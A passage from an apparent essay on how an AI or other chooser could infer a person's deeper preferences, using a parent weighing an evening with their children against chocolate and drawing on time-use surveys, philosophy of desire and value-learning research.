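It also leaves open looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. The two aims are opposites in this hand, yet her decision fits both. If she wants the money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and if she wants Bob, she has worked out from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Someone who could follow her reasoning and tell what its steps meant would know which she wanted. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says that for this reason he looks for preferences in people's internal models, the small pictures of a situation in which they mark one outcome as better than another. He thinks that people's words and actions can both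 be misleading about their preferences, but that the option they are thinking of as better is the one they prefer, at least at that moment. On a bad evening, the parent may well be thinking of an hour without the children as the better option.

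## Is being upset with one's children a preference against them?

On a bad evening, a parent may really prefer an hour without the children. What we can infer from this about the parent's attitude to the children depends on what the parent is upset about and how often such evenings happen. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on how often real parents have them.

### How parents feel from hour to hour

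The best-known evidence comes from *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004), for which 909 employed women in Texas divided the previous day into episodes. For each episode, the women noted what they had been doing and with whom, and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). The results of this Day Reconstruction Method closely match those of studies that prompt people to report their feelings on the spot, and it costs much less.

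The website Econlib (2008) reproduces the average positive feeling for 16 activities. Looking after children came twelfth, but the activities in eighth to thirteenth place, from shopping to using a computer, lie within 0.14 points of each other. According to Econlib, it is therefore fairer to say that child care is about average than to conclude, as some commentators did, that women enjoy almost everything more than their children.

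*National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) reports a later and fuller survey, based on telephone interviews with 3,982 Americans in 2006. Interviewers took each person through the previous day, and a computer then picked three quarter-hours at random. People rated how happy, stressed, sad, tired and interested they had felt in each, and how much pain they had been in. The researchers counted a quarter-hour as unpleasant if the person rated stress, sadness or pain higher than happiness.

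| Activity | Positive feeling, Texas diaries (0–6) | Happiness, phone survey (0–6) | Unpleasant share of time, phone survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 4.34 | 4.57 | 9.7% |
| Relaxing | 4.42 | 4.34 | 13.4% |
| Child care | 3.86 | 4.63 | 15.6% |
| Watching television | 4.19 | 3.91 | 18.1% |
| Housework | 3.73 | 3.55 | 24.0% |
| Paid work | 3.62 | 3.80 | 26.9% |

In the phone survey, people were about as happy looking after children as they were eating, but they found child care unpleasant about 60 per cent more often. The same pattern appears when Krueger and colleagues compare each person only with themselves at other times of day, which removes differences between cheerful and gloomy people. This weakly resembles the parent's profile, with at least as high an average and more bad moments. However, the difference in average happiness is too small to support a firm conclusion, and eating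 was clearly ahead in the Texas diaries.

The bad moments are also a minority. Suppose the parent in the table of 100 moments were averse to the evening in 16 of them, roughly the survey's figure for child care, instead of 55. The evening would total 840 − 64 = 776 and would also beat the chocolate in 84 moments, so counting and adding would agree. The example's premise therefore holds only in part for the average parent, whose time with children goes wrong more often than a meal does, but not most of the time. Counting and adding fully conflict only for a parent who is having a harder time than most.

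This comparison is rough. The phone survey had no question about anger, so it may miss some of the relevant irritation. Feeling stressed with a child is also different from wanting to be elsewhere. None of these studies had people rate chocolate.

*In Defense of Parenthood* (Nelson, Kushlev and colleagues, 2013) gives a somewhat more positive account. In one of its three studies, 186 parents reconstructed the previous day. They reported slightly more positive feeling while looking after their children than during the rest of the day (4.19 against 3.96, again out of 6) and a clearly stronger sense of meaning (4.39 against 3.85). This is compatible with the Texas ranking, because the rest of the day includes work, housework and commuting. A chooser would learn more from comparing time spent looking after children with an evening off.

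The other two studies compared parents with people who had no children. Parents were slightly happier, both among 6,906 Americans in the World Values Survey and among 329 adults who reported their feelings five times a day for a week. Saurabh Bhargava, Karim Kassam and George Loewenstein objected that parents are more likely to be married, and that married people are happier anyway. When they allowed for marriage, age, sex and income in the larger dataset, the differences in happiness and life satisfaction almost disappeared. Nelson, Kushlev and colleagues (2013) agreed in their reply, *Parents Are Slightly Happier Than Nonparents, but Causality Still Cannot Be Inferred*, that neither analysis can show whether having children makes people happier.

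That dispute matters less to the chooser than it might seem, because the parent already has children and the offer is one evening a week with them. Bhargava and his co-authors said that the within-person result from the 186 parents cannot settle whether parenthood as a whole makes people happier, but they did not contest the result itself.

Newer studies have similar findings. In *Doing exercise or sport together with one's child* (2020), mothers who answered questions during the day felt happier, calmer and less stressed when they had been with their child than when they had not. In *Parenting Young Children* (2026), couples with young children reported positive feelings more often than negative ones, though mothers reported more negative feelings than fathers did. In *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* (2026), which covers ten countries, parents and nonparents hardly differed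 in emotional wellbeing. There is still little direct evidence about particular moments, and *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Parental Well-Being and Time Use* (2025) notes that researchers have made only limited use of real-time sampling with parents.

### Pleasure and reward

People may get more from an activity than the feelings they have during it. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, had 625 members of a German university's online panel reconstruct the previous day. Besides rating their feelings, participants rated how engaged and competent they had felt in each episode, and whether it had been worthwhile, useful to others or helpful in achieving important goals. White and Dolan combined these additional ratings into a score for reward, separate from pleasure.

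Eating, resting and watching television gave more pleasure than time with children but were less rewarding. Of the activities White and Dolan compared, only paid work was significantly more rewarding than time with children. Time with children does less well when they weight each episode by its length, because episodes with children tended to be short, and eating is then more rewarding too.

People may also exaggerate the reward. Eibach and Mock (2011), in *Idealizing Parenthood to Rationalize Parental Investments*, reminded some parents only of the cost of raising children, and others of the long-term benefits too. The parents reminded only of the cost idealised parenthood more, which suggests they were partly justifying the expense to themselves. White and Dolan accept that something similar could have raised their reward scores. A chooser should therefore not rely only on what parents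 say about how much their children mean to them.

### What the bad moments are like

Parents tend to leave out the bad moments when they speak generally. When Krueger and colleagues asked 252 Texan women how much they liked each of 13 activities, child care came second. In the Texas diaries, it ranked ninth of the same 13 for enjoyment. Norbert Schwarz, who worked on both studies, explains the gap in a University of Michigan press release, *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004). He says that people asked about time with their children think of reading a story or going to the zoo, and forget the times when the children distracted them from something else. He told The Washington Times (2004) that time with children gave the women some of their best moments and some of their worst.

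Parents' enjoyment also depends on the kind of care. *Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender* (2016) describes earlier research in which parents enjoyed playing with their children more than routine physical care. A parent may dread brushing a three-year-old's teeth and look forward to the story afterwards, but a diary that records both as "child care" will average the two. Much of the unpleasantness of these hours therefore comes from the chore, or the interrupted task, and would be there with any child of that age.

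### Wanting something now and wanting it all along

Philosophers distinguish between occurrent and standing desires. An occurrent desire is currently affecting what someone feels, thinks or does, as when a thirsty person reaches for a glass. A standing desire is one that a person has even when it has no such effect. For example, a parent in a dreamless sleep still wants the children to grow up healthy.

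The table records the parent's occurrent attitude at each of 100 moments. The parent's standing preference for the children's company shows in turning down overtime on Thursdays to be home for dinner, and in finding the flat too quiet when the children are at their grandparents'. Someone who looked only at how the parent felt at 7.40 on a bad Thursday would miss that preference.

In the table, the parent's affection during bad moments either continues underneath the irritation or disappears. The distinction also suggests a third possibility, that the parent stops feeling affection but still has it as a standing preference, and feels it again when the child falls asleep on the sofa. In that case, if a chooser asked the parent to search their feelings in the middle of a quarrel, the parent could honestly answer that they felt no affection, and the chooser would still be wrong to conclude that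 the affection had ended.

However, a standing preference is not necessarily a strong one. The parent's liking for chocolate is also a standing preference that survives a night's sleep. Aversions can be standing too. A parent may dread bath time every day, even on a calm morning when no bath is due, and a chooser who put that dread down to mood would be mistaken.

We also risk attributing standing preferences to people who don't have them. Someone who would want a puppy if they saw one in a shop window does not already want a puppy. To count as standing, a preference should already affect the person's life, for instance their plans or what they notice and remember. The parent's preference for the children's company easily passes this test, because the parent's whole week is built around it.

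### Watson on wanting and valuing

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) asks whether a person sees any value in getting what they want. Watson imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. Both want these things, but neither values them at all. The mother gives drowning the child no weight, rather than a small weight that other considerations outweigh.

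Watson explains this by describing two systems within a person. The motivational system consists of whatever moves them to act. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with their beliefs about the facts, lead them to judge what is best to do. The two systems can differ because someone wants a thing they do not value at all, as the mother does, or because they value a thing but want it more strongly than its value to them justifies. Watson was responding to Harry Frankfurt, who had looked instead to people's desires about their own desires.

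If the parent's bad moments were all like the mother's urge, adding up the table would be a mistake. The 55 moments at −4 take 220 off the evening's total, as though the parent saw that much value in getting out of the evening. On Watson's view, an urge the person does not value should not count in a judgement of what is best, so the evening's total would be 450.

Most parents value rest, and some badly need it, so wanting a quiet evening is seldom like the urge to drown one's child in Watson's example. On a bad day, a parent wants to be alone more strongly than they would endorse the next morning. Someone choosing for them should then give that wish less weight, but Watson does not say how much less.

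Watson identifies a person's values with what they would describe as a good and defensible life "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". Parents can be calm and still deceive themselves. Schwarz's comparison suggests that calm parents forget the bad hours, and Eibach and Mock's experiment suggests that parents sometimes idealize parenthood to feel better about its costs. A calm parent may therefore predict badly how an evening with their children will feel. But a parent can expect bedtime to be awful and still sensibly think the evening worthwhile. A chooser can reduce the risk of self-deception by reminding the parent of a recent bad evening before asking what they want.

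In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that his earlier account had conflated valuing something with judging it to be good, since people can judge something good and remain unmoved by it. For example, a parent might agree that their children are wonderful but feel nothing about them.

### Scheffler on valuing and Velleman on love

Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) treats valuing as a lasting pattern that includes emotions as well as judgements. On his account, people who value something believe that it is valuable and treat facts about it as reasons to act. They are also prone to various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it, and tend to see those emotions as appropriate.

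Someone who values their children in this sense will be frightened when a child is late home, proud at the school play, hurt when the child says "I hate you", and sometimes angry. Being upset can thus be part of valuing the children, even though on any one occasion it counts against them in the table. Chocolate involves far fewer emotions. People enjoy it and may be briefly disappointed when the shop has run out, but few would think grief appropriate. The parent's attitude to chocolate is steady partly because little that happens to it would matter to them.

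The chooser can use Scheffler's condition about appropriate emotions to sort the bad moments. A parent who shouts because a child hit her brother may still think the next day that the anger was appropriate, and this outburst belongs to the pattern of valuing. A parent who shouts because they slept for four hours and a child hummed at breakfast will usually think the anger was not appropriate, since it came mostly from tiredness.

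Not everyone would count as valuing their children on this account, even though it treats both affection and anger as signs of valuing. A parent who felt relieved when a child got hurt, or felt nothing when the child left home for good, would not fit the pattern, however often they said that family came first.

J. David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), argues that love need not involve wanting to be with the person one loves. People can dearly love a meddlesome aunt or a cranky grandfather without wanting their company. Divorcing couples who tell their children that they still love each other but can't live together may be telling the truth. For Velleman, love is an appreciation of another person's value that lowers one's emotional defences against them. If he is right, a parent who refuses to spend an evening with the children has given no evidence of loving them less. Lowered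 defences would also help explain why a remark that a parent would shrug off from a colleague can hurt so much from their own child.

Velleman's examples only partly fit parents of young children. One can love a difficult aunt from the other end of the country, but a five-year-old needs someone there every day. If a parent never wanted the child's company, we would have reason to worry about the child, and perhaps about whether the parent loved the child. It seems safer to conclude that love is compatible with often not wanting someone's company.

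### Whether anger shows that someone cares

Scheffler's account suggests a bolder argument, that the parent's anger is evidence of how much the children matter. People rarely get angry about things that don't matter to them. Aristotle observed in the *Rhetoric* that we are angrier with friends than with other people, because we expect friends to treat us well. If the same is true of children, the chooser has been wrong to count the bad moments against the evening, and each one should count towards it.

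The argument is right that anger shows something matters to the angry person, but that something need not be the person they are angry with. Drivers get furious with strangers who cut in front of them because they care about their own safety or about not being treated with contempt. When a child interrupts a phone call, the parent's irritation may show only that the call mattered. A parent who flies into a rage when a child disobeys in front of the neighbours may care mainly about being obeyed, or about what the neighbours think.

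How much a chooser can learn from a parent's outburst depends on how much more likely it is to come from a parent who cares deeply about the children than from one who barely cares. The following three examples of outbursts use invented numbers and assume the chooser initially thinks both kinds of parent are equally likely.

| What made the parent angry | Caring parents who would react this way | Uncaring parents who would react this way | Chance that this parent cares |
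|---|---|---|---|
| The child crossed a main road alone | 90 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 75% |
| The child talked during a phone call | 50 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 50% |
| The child asked the parent to look at a drawing | 5 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 20% |

The last column shows what fraction of the parents who would react this way are caring parents. Anger about the road raises the chance that the parent cares, anger about the phone call leaves it unchanged, and anger about the drawing lowers it. A chooser would therefore go wrong by always counting outbursts in the children's favor or always counting them against the children.

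Parents get angrier with their own children than with other people's, probably in part because they care about them more. But they are also more exposed to their own children's behaviour. When their own son refuses to go to bed, they lose their evening, whereas a neighbour's son refusing doesn't affect them. A fairer comparison would be with a niece who is staying with them for the week and refuses to go to bed. What happens afterwards is often more informative than the anger. A parent who lies awake regretting what they said, and apologises before school, is unlikely to be indifferent.

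The parent is almost never upset with chocolate, but this also doesn't show that they prefer it. Chocolate can't lie or break a promise, so nobody has reason to be angry with it, however much or little they like it. The parent is upset with the children more often mostly because children can do these things.

### What the parent is upset about

The chooser recorded all 55 bad moments as aversion to the evening. They could reflect different complaints, and one way to tell these apart is to ask what would satisfy the parent.

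A parent who is angry because a child lied about homework wants the truth and perhaps an apology, and sending the child away for the evening would provide neither. The parent is angry at something the child did, and once the quarrel is over may well want to spend the evening with the child to put things right.

A parent's wish for an hour alone competes with the evening with the children, and the chooser should take it seriously. But an hour alone would satisfy it. A parent who gets the hour wants a second hour less, and would be horrified by an offer to make the arrangement permanent. The wish is only about how much time the parent spends with the children. A parent who has been alone with two toddlers since six in the morning may have this wish every day.

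Regret at being a parent is different, because it is a wish to have lived another life, which neither an apology nor an hour alone would satisfy. Of these complaints, only regret clearly opposes the standing preference itself, and only when it is more than a momentary thought. Like the mother's urge in Watson's example, "I wish I'd never had children", muttered over a flooded bathroom floor, usually isn't a considered judgment about parenthood. If the parent repeats it calmly on good days and bad days alike, it may show that they have changed their mind.

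Even lasting regret may not be directed at the children. For *Regretting Motherhood* (2015), the sociologist Orna Donath interviewed 23 Israeli mothers who said they would not become mothers if they could go back knowing what they know now. Most also said they loved their children, and distinguished the children from the role of mother. A mother like this might turn down motherhood if she could choose again and still want to spend Thursday evening with her children.

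## What makes one preference deeper than another?

A parent can be angry on most evenings of a month without turning against the children. A chooser still needs a reason to follow the preference that outlasts the anger rather than the anger itself. People often say that the lasting preference is deeper, meaning that it better represents the person. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference deeper in this sense. Some look to whether the person approves of it, and others to its place in the person's life, to what the person would want if calm and well informed, or to the reasons behind it.

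### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's answer starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. His 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. When the addict gives in, he can sensibly say that he took the drug against his will, because he sided with the other desire. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict without caring which desire moves him.

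On one account, the deeper of two desires is the one the person wants to win. A parent at a difficult bedtime may want to walk out and also want to stay until the child is asleep. If they want the desire to stay to win, it is the deeper one, even on the nights when they walk out. The evidence is what the parent says about their own desires and what they do to change them. A parent who takes a class on keeping calm, or leaves their phone in the hall before bath time, is trying to act on one desire rather than another. Similarly, someone who keeps chocolate out of the house is trying not to act on their desire to eat it.

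In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) takes a view similar to Watson's of murderous urges like the mother's. He holds that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it. The person must either accept the desire as their own or reject it, and a rejected desire has no place among their priorities.

One difficulty is that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Suppose a parent grew up believing that good parents never need time away, and so wishes they never wanted time alone. They might also wish they could get rid of that guilty wish. If a desire becomes the parent's own only when a higher desire approves of it, then the higher desire needs approval too, and so on without end. Stopping at any one level seems arbitrary.

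Frankfurt first tried to end this regress by appealing to decisive commitment, by which a person settles the matter for all higher levels at once. Later he appealed to wholeheartedness, which is being undivided in what one wants, and to satisfaction, which is having no urge to change one's state of mind. Satisfaction doesn't need a further desire to support it, because it is just the absence of a desire for change. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt stops the regress, but argues that his notion of identifying with a desire is too strong to be a criterion for being a person and that satisfaction is too weak.

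Satisfaction also seems too weak a test of depth. After years of broken sleep, a parent may stop objecting to their short temper because they have given up. Frankfurt allows that people can accept their desires in weary resignation, so the temper would count as the parent's own. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects more generally that Frankfurt's account fails because it depends on people's attitudes towards their own desires.

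Approving of a desire also doesn't show that it matters to the person. Frankfurt gives the example of an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. A person can be willing to act on it, with no conflict at any level, and not care about it. People who care about something want to go on wanting it. They feel that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and they try to refresh it if it fades. This gives the chooser something more definite to look for. A parent cares in this sense if they realise on Sunday that they have dreaded the children all week and plan a trip to the lake to enjoy them again. By contrast, few people who went off chocolate would work to get the craving back.

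### Caring without reflection

Many people who plainly care about things seldom examine their desires. Agnieszka Jaworska points out in *Caring and Internality* (2007) that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care. She argues that people can care about something, and a desire can be truly their own, without reflection. Critics of endorsement also cite Huckleberry Finn, who protects a runaway slave against his own considered judgement. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* concludes that people are autonomous when they act from their substantive commitments, and that no procedure of rational reflection can make them autonomous.

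In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman keeps a weaker form of the endorsement test, which a motive passes if the person would, on reflection, approve at least slightly of acting from it. The parent's wish for the children's company and wish to be alone would both pass, so the chooser could not use this test to rank them.

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, replaces approval with a pattern of dispositions. The pattern includes both judgements and emotions, as in Scheffler's account of valuing. People who care about something also want it for its own sake and want to go on caring about it. To test whether someone wants to go on caring, Sripada imagines a pill that would erase the attitude. Someone who cares would feel some loss at the thought of taking it, even if they had decided to do so. Most parents would be appalled by a pill that ended their love for their children,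 along with all the worry and anger, probably even on a bad night. They might not mind a pill that ended their taste for chocolate, and a parent on a diet might welcome it.

On this account, the chooser learns more from what the parent notices, fears and plans than from what the parent says, since people can be wrong about what they care about. Sripada discusses a man with a puritanical upbringing who believes he cares about sexual propriety but may care only about pleasing his family and church. Parents can make the same mistake about their children. In another example, a young father goes to a nightclub instead of his daughter's birthday party because going out matters far more to him than being with her. If he said he lived for his daughter, the way he spent his time would be evidence against his claim.

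A preference that is central to someone's life explains many of their other preferences. In Sripada's example, a student named Katya wants to catch a bus to get to class, and wants to get to class so that she can become a doctor, because she cares about relieving suffering. A preference can be at the end of such a chain without being deep. The parent wants chocolate for its own sake, but this explains little beyond a detour past the corner shop. A preference that explains a lot may not be deep either. Half of the parent's weekly plans may depend on a working car, but they would happily give up the car for a reliable bus. The parent wants the children's wellbeing for its own sake, and this also explains where they live, which shifts they accept and why they lie awake when a child has a cough.

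De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a way to calculate with such connections. He asks how an AI system could work out what people value when it has never seen them choose. People do this easily. He has never met the cousin of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, but is confident that this person would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that nearly everyone values. On his proposal, an outcome is worth what it is worth in itself, plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they value. In a simplified and rearranged form,

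V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where r(o) is the value of the outcome o in itself, P stands for the person's own estimates of probability, and the sum covers every other outcome x that o affects.

Suppose a weekly evening with the children is worth 2 to a parent in itself, and a weekly box of chocolate is worth 3. Staying close to the children in later life is worth 100 more than drifting apart, and the parent believes the evenings would raise the chance of staying close from 80 to 85 per cent. The evenings are then worth 2 + 100 × 0.05 = 7, while the chocolate, which affects nothing else, is still worth 3. If the parent believed the evenings made no difference to later closeness, they would be worth only 2 and the parent would choose the chocolate, despite loving the children just as much. How much the parent's love adds to the value of the evenings therefore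 depends on what the parent thinks the evenings would do.

Sripada designed his account to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do, so a chooser needs to be careful in borrowing it. Sripada allows the deep self to contain flaws such as vanity and self-indulgence, and an action can express the self even if only a small part of the self supports it. This makes sense for responsibility, since we hold people responsible for what they do out of vanity. But if a parent shouts because they care too much about being obeyed, the depth of that care doesn't give a chooser who wants to benefit the parent a reason to promote it.

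### What the parent would want if calm and informed

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton held that what is good for someone depends on what they would want under better conditions, for example if they had no false beliefs, reasoned without mistakes and had the relevant facts vividly in mind. Some versions ask what this better-informed person would want their actual self to want, which can give a different answer. A fully informed parent would not want to ask the teacher how their son was doing, because they would already know, but they would want their actual self to ask.

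How the parent's preferences change when they learn something is evidence of which preference is deeper. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking hardly affects their health, and he leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke. Similarly, a parent may turn down the evenings because they think the children don't care whether a parent is there. If the parent wants the evenings after a teacher mentions that the children look forward to them all week, the parent had turned them down because of a mistaken belief.

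Listening only to the calm parent is harder to justify, because it would exclude most of the 55 bad moments before anyone had asked what they were about. Sripada argues that calm does not guarantee that a judgement reflects the person's real view. The man with the puritanical upbringing might still think sex sinful in his calmest hours, and only lust might show him his real view. Anger could do the same for a parent who has handled every bedtime alone for three years and first complains about it in a rage.

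Another objection is that the idealised person may have little in common with the actual one. Someone who vividly knew every life open to them, including all the childless ones, might find family evenings tedious, and it is unclear why their wishes should have authority over a parent who has lived only one life. Asking what the idealised person would want for the actual parent only partly helps, because their advice might still reflect tastes the parent does not share. Sripada, who cites Connie Rosati and Velleman among the critics, finds the counterexamples to such theories compelling, if not decisive.

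The objection is much weaker against small corrections. A parent who learns that the children enjoy the evenings is still recognisably the same person, and can say whether this changes their mind. The chooser can therefore correct particular mistakes without imagining a parent who knows everything. Frankfurt also leaves room for such corrections. He doesn't settle whether importance depends on what people care about or on what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and he thinks his view is compatible with either.

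### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers are wrong to treat preferences as basic facts about people. Knowing that someone ranks A above B does not explain why. On their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, including values as specific as health, honesty and beauty.

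One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the results as far as they can, and acts on the resulting ranking. On a good day, a parent might judge that an evening with the children would be good for their relationship, fair to a partner who looked after them on Tuesday, and bad for getting some rest, and want it on balance. On a bad day, the parent might make the same three judgements but give more weight to rest, or might be too angry to think about the relationship at all. The parent would refuse the evening in both of these cases, so the chooser would have to ask why to tell them apart.

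A preference may be deeper when it rests on values that support many of the person's other preferences, though this is not a theory of depth. The chooser can test for this with a new offer. A parent who wants Thursday evenings with their children because the children are growing up fast should also be interested in taking them swimming on Saturdays, and will not accept an evening with the neighbours' children as a substitute. If the parent wants chocolate because it is sweet, caramel may do just as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we are unlikely to predict people's preferences about new options in a way they would endorse unless we know their reasons.

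The reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge psychological theories on which reasons do not typically cause what people do, and reply that reasons can still justify it. This only partly reassures someone choosing for a parent, since the parent can find a respectable justification for almost anything. The parent's reasons may also sometimes fail to rank the options. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A parent might face a similar difficulty in choosing between a child's school play and a last visit to a dying friend, but is unlikely to face it in choosing between the children and chocolate.

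Frankfurt argues that children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, rather than ordinarily being loved because the parents see exceptional value in them. That love creates reasons to act for the children's good. If he is right, a parent's inability to say why these children matter more to them than others doesn't show that the preference is shallow. Frankfurt disagrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues less than it seems, because they count desires and acts of will among people's reasons.

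### Whether a deep preference must be steady

None of these accounts measures depth by how often a preference wins. The taste for chocolate is steady, but a parent could lose it without much changing in their life. Some steady attitudes reflect the person even less. Sripada describes someone who is afraid of ordinary house spiders and considers the fear completely irrational. She may feel it whenever she sees one, yet nothing she cares about supports it.

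A preference can also be deep even if it rarely shows. In another of Sripada's examples, Jeeves nearly always defers to his disagreeable boss, but after yet another insult he angrily tells him to back off. The outburst is out of character, but it may still express a real concern for being treated with respect. Someone might even care about a thing without ever showing it, because something else blocks the usual signs, just as a poison is still a poison when an antidote prevents it from killing anyone. Severe depression, for example, might stop a parent from showing that they care about their child. But a chooser could use this argument to attribute any care to anyone, so they need separate evidence, such as how the parent behaved before the depression.

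Frankfurt connects caring with coherence over time, but he means a coherence that people help to maintain. The parent's wish for the children's company lapses and they restore it, whereas their taste for chocolate stays steady without effort. A chooser who only counted the moments when the parent held each preference would notice the lapses but not the parent's effort to restore the wish.

*Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues against the ideal of wholeheartedness, the view that a harmonious self is healthy and a consistent will is ethically best. Sripada holds that it is irrational to believe two things one considers incompatible, but that caring about two such things is a normal part of human life.

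Armstrong proposes that consistency matters only so far as the person wants it. He sees nothing inconsistent in wanting to eat when he is hungry but not after lunch, or in having a place in his diet for both chocolate fondue and vegetables. A cycle of dieting, overeating and fasting would be inconsistent, but no sharp line separates it from the behaviour of a sensible eater, who also indulges on some days, holds back on others and occasionally fasts.

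His other example is a person who wants a certain amount of social contact in an average week. An observer could call this an error because one either wants company or doesn't. They could also accept it as a genuine preference about the average, or treat it as a means to something else, such as feeling connected, which virtual friends or a drug might provide instead. Each reading goes wrong if it is applied to everything. Treating all variation as error would leave people with hardly any preferences, while treating none of it as error would make every mood swing a true preference. An observer who always looked for a simpler goal might conclude that someone with delicious food could do without friends.

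Armstrong would choose between these readings by asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. His favourite film depends on his mood. He would want to keep his changes of mood, but with more control over them, and might get rid of some very bad ones. A parent might similarly want to keep the wish for an occasional hour alone but lose the temper that makes them dread bath time. Suppose 20 of the parent's 55 bad moments came from temper. Without those 20, the evening would beat the chocolate in a direct comparison by 45 moments to 35, and leaving out just 11 would be enough for it to win.

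*Learning (meta-)preferences* develops this idea for AI systems that learn what people want. It counts a factor in someone's decisions as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level, and it assumes that higher-level preferences override lower ones. People can also approve, at a higher level, of exceptions to their own rules. For example, many people want their choices not to depend on options they turn down. A dinner guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks this rule, because they would have left that piece if the largest one hadn't been there. On reflection, they would probably approve of their choice.

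The proposal faces the regress that troubled Frankfurt, and *Learning (meta-)preferences* just stops after three levels of preferences about preferences. Letting higher levels override lower ones would also be bad for the guilty parent who wishes they never wanted an hour alone, because the chooser would have to give them no time to themselves. Meta-preferences can also change with mood. In a rage, the parent may think the rage entirely justified and see no reason to be more patient. A meta-preference that changes with mood is different from a conditional one, such as wanting to keep wanting the evenings for as long as the children enjoy them, which the parent can hold in every mood.

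### Where the accounts divide

On all four accounts, an ordinary parent's preference for their children is deeper than their taste for chocolate. The parent wants to be moved by it, plans their life around it, would keep it if they knew more and can usually give reasons for acting on it. But that doesn't settle whether the parent should get one more evening with the children. An exhausted parent might endorse a night off on reflection, for good reasons that come from caring about the children.

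The accounts disagree about less ordinary parents. The table shows whether the parent's wish for the weekly evening would count as deep.

| Parent | Endorsement | Caring | Better information | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans each week around the evening but never thinks about their own desires | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Wishes they wanted the evening more, but never misses the children | Perhaps | No | Depends on what they learn | Depends on why they wish it |
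| Wants the evening only because they wrongly think the children need it | Yes | Yes, through caring about the children | No | No |

The case of the parent who never thinks about their own desires is a good reason not to require endorsement. The parent who wishes they wanted the evening more is harder to judge. The wish may come from guilt, or it may be the start of a change the parent will bring about. A chooser could reasonably offer a few evenings and see whether the parent begins to look forward to them. The parent with the false belief cares about what the children need and is wrong only about what that is, so the chooser should correct the belief and ask again.

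The best starting point therefore seems to be evidence of what the parent cares about, corrected for false beliefs and checked against the kind of person they say they want to be. But even when it is clear which preference is deeper, the parent's tiredness and liking for chocolate are still real, so the chooser needs a rule for how much weight to give a shallower preference against a deeper one.

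## What do rules for combining conflicting preferences say about the parent?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many rules for turning a person's conflicting preferences into a single decision, and they give different results for the parent. Some rules use only the parent's choices. Others also use how strongly the parent feels at each moment, how the parent sees the year as a whole, or what the parent approves of.

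### The majority of moments

The simplest rule gives each moment one vote. The chocolate beats the evening by 55 votes to 45, and would still win if the good moments were worth +1,000, because votes don't measure how strong a preference is. The rule assumes that getting their way matters as much to the parent in a bad moment as in a good one.

It also assumes the chooser has picked a fair sample of moments. Six more good moments in the hundred would reverse the result. A chooser who calls at bedtime will mostly hear no, but one who calls an hour later, when the children are asleep, may mostly hear yes.

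### Choices that are never reversed

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a much more cautious rule. One option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In their notation, x P* y if

y ∉ C(X, d) for every X containing both x and y, and for every d,

where X is a set of options, d is a condition under which the person chooses, and C(X, d) is what they choose. When the person's choices between two options conflict, the rule leaves the two unranked.

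The parent sometimes chooses the evening over the chocolate and sometimes the chocolate over the evening, so the rule doesn't rank them. It doesn't rank the evening against getting neither. It doesn't even rank the chocolate above getting neither, because the parent turned the chocolate down five times. Under this rule, a chooser who gave the parent neither would have done nothing wrong.

If the parent had wanted the chocolate in all 100 moments, the rule would rank having it above not having it, while the evening would stay unranked. The rule would then protect a mild taste but not a strong preference that wavers. It also protects the children's safety, because the parent puts that above chocolate in every mood.

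Bernheim and Rangel defend the rule by proving that every other rule that never overrules a choice settles fewer comparisons. So a chooser who puts the evening above the chocolate must overrule what the parent chose in 55 moments, and one who puts the chocolate first must overrule what the parent chose in 45. They also prove that the rule never produces a cycle, so nobody can drain money from a chooser who follows it.

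If a person's preferences are consistent within each mood, as the parent's are, the rule amounts to treating the moods as separate people and calling a change an improvement only if all of them prefer it. Even a rare mood can therefore block a change. Bernheim and Rangel show that their rule comes close to standard economic analysis when the anomalies in someone's behaviour are small. By "small" they mean that every choice is close to the best one, not that bad choices are rare, so one furious refusal in a thousand would still leave the evening unranked.

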